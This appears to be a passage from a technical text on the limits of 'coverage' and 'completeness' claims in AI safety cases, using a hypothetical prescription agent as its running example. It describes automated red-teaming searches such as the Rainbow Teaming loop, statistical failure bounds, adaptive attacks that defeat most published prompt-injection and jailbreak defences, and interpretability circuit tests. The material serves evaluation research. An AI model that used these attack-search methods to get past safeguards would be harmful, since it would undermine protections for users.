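Developers and researchers use "coverage" for at least five different quantities.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of harm | How many kinds of harm on a list the team tried or produced | Harms that are not on the list, and how hard the team tried within each category |
| Styles of attack | How many known ways of misleading the model the team tried | Styles that nobody has listed or invented |
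| Variety of prompts | How much the prompts differ from one another | Whether all of them miss the same danger |
| Hours spent | Effort | Where the effort went |
| Failures no longer found | Whether one search has run dry | Whether a different search would find more |

Some of these figures count successful attacks rather than attempts. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage as the number of threat categories, out of six, that the search "activated". This is a sensible way to compare search programs on a weak model, but it would be confusing in a safety case, because a perfectly safe model would score zero, and so would any model tested by an incompetent red team. The developer needs to report what the team tried as well as what worked.

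An average success rate can hide a model's weakness to one style of attack. Suppose the team tries 100 styles equally often and 1% of the attacks succeed. Every style might work 1% of the time, or one style might always work and the other 99 never. In the second case, the model is much easier to attack because an attacker can use the style that always works. For this reason, *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads), recommends that evaluators report coverage of techniques alongside the success rate.

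Variety is the easiest of the five to mistake for completeness. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) aimed to ensure "comprehensive coverage" with 120 scenarios in each domain. As evidence, it reports that the scenarios ranged from simple to complex, that each type of attack made up 15–25% of the total, and that the scenarios' mean similarity was below 0.7, on a scale where 1 means practically the same text. These checks compare the scenarios with one another and with the testers' own list of types. The prescription agent's developer could write 120 very different renewal requests without mentioning stopping a drug in any of them.

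*ASPIRE* (2026) measures variety more formally. Suppose the testers sort the failures they find into K categories, and p₁ to p_K are the shares in each. Two standard measures are:

- Normalised entropy: H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K) / ln K
- Gini-Simpson index: G = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²)

When failures are split equally among four categories, H is 1 and G is 0.75. If 97% of the failures are in one category and 1% in each of the others, H falls to 0.12 and G to 0.06, so both measures are low when a search keeps exploiting one weakness. Entropy also falls when a category is empty, with H at 0.79 if the failures are spread evenly over only three of the four. But neither measure changes if the list is missing a fifth category that it should have included.

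Hours of testing are the least informative evidence of coverage, because a team can double them by repeating the same tests. They are still worth reporting, because they let a reader dismiss a claim of thorough testing when the team spent only an afternoon on it. There was no complete account of the resources used in any of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined.

The last kind of claim often follows what Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles, in which a team attacks the system, engineers repair it, and the team attacks again until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. This is a good way to improve a system, but the cycle ends when that team's methods stop working. A different search may still find more hazards, as one did at the Risø distillation unit.

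Automated red teams are especially prone to stop finding new kinds of failure while some remain. *AutoPI* reports that OpenAI's program GPT-Red narrowed to a small class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender, and that two of the seven strategies in another program supplied about 80% of its examples. OpenAI now requires its red-teaming program not to settle on one style, and Google DeepMind rewards its program for new techniques rather than new wordings. Testers can also estimate how many kinds of failure they have missed, or plant flaws to see whether the search finds them, but a bare report that failures have stopped appearing includes neither check.

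### Filling a grid automatically

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, made coverage the explicit goal of an automated search. Their program fills a grid of ten categories of harm by ten styles of attack, such as role play, and keeps the most effective prompt it has found for each of the 100 cells. It starts with a set of generated prompts and then repeats these steps:

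1. Pick a prompt at random from the grid.
2. Choose a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
3. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite the prompt twice, once for the new cell's category of harm and once for its style of attack.
4. Discard the result if it is too similar to the original prompt.
5. Otherwise, send it to the model under test and record the response.
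6. Have another language model, the judge, compare this response with the response to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that produced the more unsafe response keeps the cell.

The method adapts a search algorithm called MAP-Elites, which sorts solutions into cells by type and keeps the best one in each cell instead of only the best overall. Moving prompts between cells matters because a prompt that works for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to work for another. The full program did better than a version that ignored its earlier prompts and a version that rewrote prompts only within their own cells.

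After 2,000 rounds, about 92 of the 100 prompts drew unsafe responses from each of two Llama models, and 98 drew them from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 classified the responses as safe or unsafe. Its labels matched those of human raters 81% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (83%).

A nearly full grid is excellent evidence that a model is unsafe. If a developer retrains the model and the program then finds nothing in any cell, it may still have missed something. Running 2,000 rounds over 100 cells gives about 20 attempts per cell, and each cell contains an unlimited number of possible prompts. As in a HAZOP, examining a cell doesn't mean finding everything in it. Samvelyan and colleagues call their search open-ended because it can keep generating new prompts, but the two lists along the edges of the grid are fixed.

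Later methods reused or extended those lists. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) took its harm categories from Llama Guard 3, an existing safety classifier, and its attack styles from an enlarged version of the Rainbow Teaming list. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) argued that Rainbow Teaming and its successor *RainbowPlus* (2025) vary the harm and the style but not the supposed writer of the prompt. It added personas, including security experts and ordinary users, and generated new ones during the search. For the prescription agent, one persona could be an anxious patient with a tooth extraction next week.

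Microsoft's red team found another missing dimension when it tested a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused dangerous requests in text but often complied when the same kind of request came in an image. A grid of only text prompts would have made the model look much safer than it was.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026), a recent example of the approach, tests AI agents with 9 categories of risk and 12 attack strategies, which make 108 combinations. Its first 500 successful attacks included every category and every strategy. They covered more than 95 combinations in one setting and more than 65 in another, so nearly 40% of the combinations in the second setting may still have had no successful attack, although coverage continued to grow. Because as few as 12 well-chosen attacks could include every category and strategy, a developer who reports full coverage of both should also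 report how many combinations the team covered.

### The bound from clean tests

Clean tests, meaning tests in which nothing goes wrong, do support a precise claim about the rate of failure. If each use of a system has the same probability p of failing, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

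p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a developer runs n tests and sees no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so the result is still compatible with 300 failures in a million uses. To claim a rate below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

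This bound is easy to check, but it depends on three conditions that red-teaming often breaks. One is that the tests are independent. If the developer makes 10,000 tests by rewording 100 basic requests 100 times each, and the rewordings don't affect the results, the developer has effectively run only 100 tests. The bound is then 3%, a hundred times higher.

The tests must also detect every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models work well as judges of simple matters, such as whether a response contains explicit sexual content, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. For the prescription agent, a pharmacist would have to read at least a sample of the results that the judge marked as clean.

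Finally, the tests must resemble actual use. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that many studies never define what their attack success rate estimates. They ask researchers to state which responses count as harmful, which harmful goals attackers have, how common each goal is, and what attackers can do. Without such a definition, nobody can tell which population the 3/n bound applies to.

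The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If a request gets a harmful response 1% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Two laboratories could therefore report 1% and 63% for the same model and request, and both would be right. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such rates to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

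### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer can get more out of a clean test than "no failure" by asking how close it came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, use the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that the model has refused once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and forecast how high it will be for the worst query in a much larger set:

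1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, which gives a forecast of the highest score among n queries.

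The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which implies that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries to the prescription agent has a 6 in a million chance of producing advice to stop a needed drug, so −log p is 12, using natural logarithms. The worst of 1,000 queries has a chance of about 1 in 8,100, so −log p is 9, or 0.75 times its previous value. If each further tenfold increase in queries has the same effect, −log p would be 6.75 for 10,000 queries and about 5.06 for 100,000, which is a chance of roughly 1 in 160. The developer might never have seen the agent give this advice, but would have good reason to expect it after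 release.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a broader set of tests of the worst query, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. This is an important advantage because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

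The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but a model's answers to these questions may not match what it does in open-ended settings.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same population as the test queries and that users don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on sets at most a thousand times larger than the test set. They expect the method to extrapolate further, but deployed models answer billions of queries a day, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold extension. The method also works only for behaviours that somebody has already named. It can show that the prescription agent will probably advise stopping a drug, but only if the developer has thought of that behaviour.

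### Attackers who choose their inputs

Both the 3/n bound and the forecasts assume that future inputs are drawn at random from a population, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If f(x) is the probability that input x causes a failure, random testing estimates the average of f(x) over the population, while the attacker looks for an x that makes f(x) as large as possible.

Suppose that one request in a million contains a phrase that always makes the prescription agent approve a sedative. There is a 99% chance that the phrase never appears in 10,000 random tests, in which case the developer correctly calculates an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. But a patient who discovers the phrase can use it every time and post it on a forum. The failure rate among readers who use it is then 100%. The bound applies only to the population that the developer sampled, which doesn't represent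 the forum's readers.

Researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after seeing the finished defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that any proposal for a defence must include such attacks. It also suggests trying many attacks and counting the defence as broken on an input if any of them works. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the inputs, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who uses both succeeds on every input.

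Trying an adaptive attack does not guarantee finding a defence's weaknesses either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen published defences for machine-learning systems whose inventors had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have been enough against all thirteen.

Defences for language models have followed the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them, some against jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get around a model's restrictions, and some against prompt injection. The inventors had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) found average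 attack success rates of about 92% against two defended web agents, which are AI systems that operate websites for a user.

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| SnapGuard, first web agent | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, second web agent | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, first web agent | 70.4% | 74.1% |

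The first two rows are from Nasr and colleagues and the others from the web-agent benchmark. The rates come from different tests, so they don't show which defence is best. Within each row, the defence is the same and only the attacks differ. A safety case that cited the left-hand figure for MetaSecAlign would have understated the risk from a determined attacker almost fiftyfold.

These attackers had large computing budgets, and Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence. Most patients would not put that much effort into getting a sedative, and the weaker defences may still stop casual attempts. Adaptive attacks also aren't always stronger than fixed ones. Google DeepMind tested eight defences for its Gemini model with three attacks each, and the fixed version did better than the adaptive one in 8 of the 24 cases, according to *Lessons from Defending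 Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). A careful team would therefore run both and report the result that is worse for the defence.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every one, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because only one of them had to succeed in each scenario, and attack programs may have improved since. But the automated search alone would have made nearly a third of those scenarios look safe.

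A list of past attacks can never be adequate evidence of coverage against people who will read the list. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They contrast this with cryptography, where a formal definition of security covers every attacker with a given amount of computing power, including those using methods nobody has invented yet. Nobody has a comparable proof for what a language model will say, although limiting the prescription agent to eight approved questions would restrict its messages whatever the prompt.

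### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that when companies and governments offer red-teaming as the answer to every risk, it verges on "security theater", measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what the testers should report. A US presidential order mentioned red-teaming eight times without settling these questions. All six exercises they examined uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to cancel a release. An internal team may be reluctant to recommend cancelling a release, and an external team usually lacks the power to insist on it.

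In a review of 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone would call unacceptable, such as leaking private information. If this imbalance carries over into practice, the most carefully covered categories may not be the most dangerous.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism but reply from experience that standard safety tests measure kinds of harm already defined, whereas a red team can discover new ones. As models became more persuasive, for example, Microsoft's team investigated whether criminals could use one to run automated scams. In another operation, it found a serious weakness in an outdated video-processing component outside the AI model. The team uses automation to cover more ground, but relies on people to decide which risks matter, assess answers on specialised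 subjects and notice how a distressed user might take a reply.

Feffer and colleagues concede that, in every exercise they studied, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They want developers to use red-teaming alongside other evaluations and to disclose which significant risks the team knowingly left untested.

The two sides therefore agree that red-teaming finds real problems. The charge of theatre applies when a developer treats the search as proof that no others exist, and Microsoft's team doesn't claim that. One of its eight lessons is that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They propose aiming instead to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain.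 A red team can support a claim to have done this by reporting how much time, skill and money its successful attacks required. This works less well for harms without an attacker, such as the case of the patient with the blood thinner, where no one had to spend anything to cause the harm.

### How system cards word the claim

AI developers publish much of their test evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The wording has to be careful because events can quickly make it outdated. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable 5 as a model "made safe for general use", with safeguards deliberately set to block too much rather than too little. A jailbreak discovered after the release prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model was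 back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases".

For that technique, the 99% is a useful measure of how well Anthropic repaired a known fault, but it doesn't indicate how many other techniques exist.

Anthropic's later system cards make a narrower claim. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, states, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, uses almost the same words. This statement only describes the results of a search, so it would remain true if somebody found such a jailbreak the next day. It also doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks. For both models, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its safeguards, even though this blocks some harmless requests. That is a reasonable precaution when nobody can list all future attacks.

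The more likely the testers were to find a jailbreak if one existed, the more such a sentence should reassure a reader. Let c be the claim that no critical jailbreak exists, and e the report that the testers found none. If c is true, e is certain. If a jailbreak does exist and the testers had an 80% chance of finding it, the probability of e is 0.2, and the measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is (1 − 0.2) / (1 + 0.2), or 0.67. If they had only a 10% chance, the measure is (1 − 0.9) / (1 + 0.9), or 0.05, and the report is almost no evidence for c. The sentence in the card is the same in both cases, so a reader also needs to know who searched, for how long, with what access, and whether the same team had found such jailbreaks in earlier models that were known to have them.

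## Claiming that a circuit explains all of a model's behaviour

A red team sees only what a model does with the inputs the team tries, so it can easily miss a rare phrase that makes the prescription agent approve a sedative. But the mechanism that responds to the phrase is inside the network, so a researcher who understood the network well enough might find it without sending the phrase. This is the appeal of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a neural network's algorithms from its parts. Its version of the completeness claim is that researchers have found every part responsible for a behaviour.

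### Heads, features, circuits and ablation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its layers consist mainly of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of neurons that process the information at each token. Features are patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, such as "this text mentions kidney disease".

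A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that features describe a model's activity in isolation, while a circuit shows how parts work together across layers to produce an output.

Researchers test circuits by ablation, which means disabling some parts of the network and measuring what changes. The simplest way is to set a part's output to zero, but this can disrupt more than the researcher intended, because later parts may depend on its usual output. Many researchers instead substitute the part's average output over similar texts, or its output on one different text.

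### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit behind one narrow skill of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The model's score, F, is how strongly it predicts the right name minus how strongly it predicts the wrong one, averaged over many such sentences. To score a circuit, the researchers ablated every attention head outside it.

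Let M be the whole model, C a circuit, and C − K the circuit with a set of parts K removed. The paper sets three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit does the task about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the two stay alike when they lose the same parts. For every subset K of C, |F(C − K) − F(M − K)| is small.
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no useless parts. For every part v in C, there is some set K of other parts for which |F(C − K) − F(C − K − v)| is large.

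The completeness criterion is meant to detect redundancy. Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and either can supply the right name alone. The model scores 3 with one or both heads, and 0 with neither. A researcher finds A and proposes it as the whole circuit.

| Part removed | Score of the circuit (A only) | Score of the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |

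The circuit is perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete because the model can still do the task without it. If the researcher adds B, the circuit and the model get the same score whichever heads are removed, so the new circuit is complete. It is also minimal, but removing A alone changes nothing, so the researcher has to remove B first to see that A matters.

Suppose the prescription agent's developer finds and disables an attention head that makes the model tell patients to stop taking their tablets. If a redundant head can produce the same behaviour, the model will keep giving that advice.

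### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. The heads find the names in the sentence, rule out the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The whole model scored 3.56 and ranked the right name above the other in 99.3% of sentences. The circuit scored 0.46 lower, which is 87% of the model's score.

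The model had backup heads, like the one in the example. When the researchers disabled all three heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

A full test of completeness has to try every subset of the circuit. With 26 heads there are 2^26 subsets, or about 67 million, and each requires scoring both the circuit and the model on many sentences. Wang and colleagues judged this intractable. A large computing budget might manage it today for such a small model, but every extra part doubles the number of subsets, and a circuit with 100 parts would have about 10^30. The researchers therefore searched for bad subsets in three ways:

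1. They chose subsets at random, and the circuit and the model stayed close.
2. They removed whole groups of heads, with the same result.
3. They built subsets one head at a time, always choosing the head that most increased the difference. The circuit and the model then differed by as much as 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score.

The circuit therefore failed the completeness test, although it had looked complete on random subsets. The subsets that made it fail mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what they had in common. Published defences against prompt injection similarly looked safe until somebody searched for attacks that would break them.

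The paper also shows that faithfulness alone can be misleading. A simpler circuit left out the backup heads and some heads that work against the right answer. It differed from the model by only 0.1, which made it more faithful than the full circuit, but random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete.

Even a perfect result would have applied only to attention heads, because the researchers left all the MLPs running. Yet the model could not do the task when they disabled every MLP after the first. The sentences also came from only 15 templates.

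Understanding the circuit did help the researchers find a failure outside those templates. Since the heads rule out whichever name appears twice, they added a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They acknowledge that somebody could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. Some heads also behaved in a way they never had on the original sentences, so the circuit did not fully explain the failure.

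### Scores that depend on the test

The figure of 87% depends heavily on how the researchers carried out the ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices in such a test, including whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them, and what to replace the missing activity with. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same choices.

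They then scored the name circuit again with other combinations. Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score substantially. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median well above 100%, so the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Substituting activity from one other sentence, instead of an average, tended to lower the score.

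The circuit's score as a percentage of the model's also depends on the order of the arithmetic. In an invented example, the model scores 6 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 2. Averaging the scores first gives 2.5 / 3.5, or 71%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The second method also gave substantially higher figures on the real circuit.

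The name circuit also matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. A good average is not enough for a safety case, because the circuit and the model may behave differently on the rare request that leads to harm. Miller and colleagues encourage researchers to report the worst case as well.

Their most important point is that the ablation partly defines the task. The original study replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name appears twice, but keeps anything those sentences share, including the fact that a name should come next. The resulting circuit explains how the model predicts one name over the other, but not how it comes to predict a name at all. If the outputs were set to zero instead, the circuit would have to include that mechanism too.

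The same reasoning applies to a mechanism that stays inactive on all the test sentences. Ablating it changes nothing, so no circuit for the task will include it, and leaving it out won't worsen the completeness score. If none of the developer's test requests contains the hidden phrase that gets a sedative approved, a circuit for approving sedatives could pass every test and still omit the part of the network that responds to that phrase. The developer still has to choose the right inputs, even when looking inside the network.

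### Statistical tests of six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applies three strict tests to six published circuits. First, the circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model on a given input as the model is to outperform the circuit. Second, when the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's. Third, every connection in the circuit should be necessary.

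| Circuit | Equivalent to the model | Nothing relevant remains without it | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier pattern | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing program documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The synthetic circuits passed every test, but people had written their algorithms and compiled them into a network. The next two circuits came from very small models. The last two came from GPT-2 small, the largest model in the study, and failed every test. The test in the middle column comes closest to measuring completeness. With the name circuit removed, the rest of the model still held information about the task.

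The name circuit missed some parts that the model used and included others it didn't need. Removing about 20% of its connections had little effect on how well it matched the model.

The circuits still have some value despite these results. The name circuit matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so the researchers had clearly found something real. The failures are firmer evidence than some of the passes, because a circuit passes the first two tests unless the data show a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often those tests miss one.

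### Several explanations of one behaviour

A circuit that passed all these tests might still not be the only explanation that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

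A network can build XOR from simpler logical steps in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both methods always give the same answers, but through different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues found many circuits in the network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any one circuit. They also started with an algorithm and looked for where the network might carry it out. They tested each match by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm and the corresponding activity in the network, then comparing the outputs. Two different algorithms passed perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

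They selected circuits by whether the outputs matched, which tests faithfulness, so the stricter completeness criterion might have eliminated some of the circuits. They also discuss whether a unique explanation is necessary. An engineer who only wants to predict or change a behaviour may be content with any explanation that works, but a safety case needs more than that if it uses the explanation to rule something out. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the explanations agree on all of them, whereas two explanations of a language model could agree on every prompt the developer tried and disagree about the next one.

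A model may also use different mechanisms for inputs that people regard as the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different variants of one task could share few connections and transfer poorly between them. It therefore proposes grouping examples by how the model processes them and finding a circuit for each group. The prescription agent, for example, might use a dozen mechanisms for what its developer regards as the single task of answering questions about stopping a drug.

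An explanation may also describe nothing real. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that a standard analysis detected regions that seemed to respond to human emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, an explanation is poor evidence if the same method would have produced an equally convincing one when there was nothing to explain. A developer can easily check this by also running the method on a random network.

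### Attribution graphs and error nodes

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, also have a completeness score. A graph traces how a model arrived at one output for one prompt. The researchers train a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then draw the features that were active on the prompt, with arrows showing how strongly each one influenced the others and the output.

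The substitute never matches the MLPs exactly. Error nodes add back the difference, but they have no interpretation and no arrows leading into them. The completeness score is the share of incoming influence that comes from features or the words of the prompt rather than from error nodes. It gives more weight to the parts of the graph that matter more for the output.

For example, suppose a graph has an output with a weight of 1 and one intermediate feature with a weight of 0.5. Error nodes supply 10% of the influence on the output and 40% of the influence on the feature. The score is

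(1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.8

An error node resembles the "other" entry at the bottom of a hazard list, except that it has a measured size. This is an improvement, because a reader can see roughly how much of the computation the graph leaves unexplained. But size is a poor guide to danger, since a small error node could contain the one influence that turned safe advice into harmful advice.

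The score also leaves out part of the mechanism. A graph treats the earlier words that each attention head attended to as fixed, so it can score well without showing why the model attended to "tooth extraction" and ignored "blood thinner". Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a perfect graph would explain only one answer to one patient.

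### Three claims that share a word

Interpretability researchers use "complete" for claims of very different strength, and a safety case can easily slide from one to another.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit is complete for one task on one set of inputs | Ablation of many subsets, including a search for the worst | Other tasks, other inputs, and parts that were inactive in the tests |
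| The list of features is complete for the model | The listed features reproduce the model's activity with almost no loss | Harm from a combination of harmless features |
| No dangerous mechanism exists | A proof, or an examination of every mechanism for every kind of danger | Harm from an ordinary mechanism that receives bad information |

The first row does not support the third. A complete circuit for approving methotrexate would give the developer no information about whether the model also has a mechanism for flattering patients who want sedatives.

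The second claim is closer to the third but still falls short of it. One feature might represent blood thinners, another upcoming surgery, and another the advice to stop a medicine. All three are useful in a medical model. A reviewer could read a complete list of features, find nothing alarming, and miss the combination that led to the stroke.

Even the third claim does not show that the agent is safe, because a model with no dangerous mechanism can still act on an outdated record.

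### The hope of listing every feature

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic wrote that if they could list all of a model's features, they could search the list for deception or manipulation and, if they found neither, have some confidence that the model would never do such things. This approach is called enumerative safety. It would give an AI developer something like the pharmacists' grid, but with rows that come from the model instead of from what the developer can imagine.

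The main tool for making such a list has been the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to describe the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, and then to rebuild the activity from that description. If the dictionary were complete, researchers could replace the original activity with the rebuilt version and the model would work as before.

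Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits of autoencoder features means inserting autoencoders at several layers, which could reduce performance further.

This was hard to see in published scores because they measured the increase in the model's average prediction error on a linear scale, where it looked small. Bushnaq points out that an autoencoder could capture only half of the features, or even a tenth, and still raise the error by only a small fraction of a unit. A dictionary could therefore look nearly complete while missing most features. Rare features, such as a mechanism that responds to one request in a million, would probably be the easiest to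 miss because they contribute least to the average. Newer autoencoders may be better, but a low average error would still be weak evidence that a dictionary is complete.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the dictionary was unnecessary in the first place. Nick Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons and that nobody could understand a network without first untangling them. Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence, and that most neurons in modern models make sense if researchers study them directly with better tools. A 2023 project at OpenAI had rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and researchers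 don't yet understand only 2–4%. (The audits count what the essay calls neuron "poles".)

If this holds up, it would help with coverage. A network has a fixed number of neurons, and a computer can list them all, whereas a dictionary of features can always be missing an entry. The remaining doubt would be whether the descriptions of the neurons are accurate. The essay presents its thesis as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how the researcher distinguishes one job from two and how much weight they give to weak activity. For example, a neuron labelled "mentions of sedatives" may do something else when it is only slightly active.

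If 2–4% of a network with a million neurons is not understood, that is 20,000 to 40,000 neurons. Explaining the rest would be an excellent scientific result, but it would not justify the claim that no dangerous mechanism exists, because the remaining neurons could easily contain one. Even a correct description of every neuron would not describe everything the neurons can do together.

### Proofs about very small models

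One kind of interpretability result does cover every input. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small networks trained to find the largest number in a short list.

Four numbers from 0 to 63 make 64^4 possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them is already a proof and requires no understanding of the network, but it becomes infeasible as the lists get longer. The researchers instead used what they knew about the mechanism. The network's attention head attends more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A proof that establishes how much stronger this attention is, and puts a limit on how much everything else can interfere, can cover millions of lists without running the network on each one.

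"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds on performance. The proof therefore tests the explanation, because a researcher with a wrong or partial account of the network will get a bound too weak to be useful, whereas a wrong account of a circuit can still score well on average.

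The main obstacle was noise. A trained network deviates from the tidy algorithm in many small ways, with no pattern that can be used in a proof. These deviations mostly cancel out when the network runs, but a short proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, and the worst cases add up. Later work extended the method to the MLP of a small network that does modular addition, the arithmetic used for hours on a clock.

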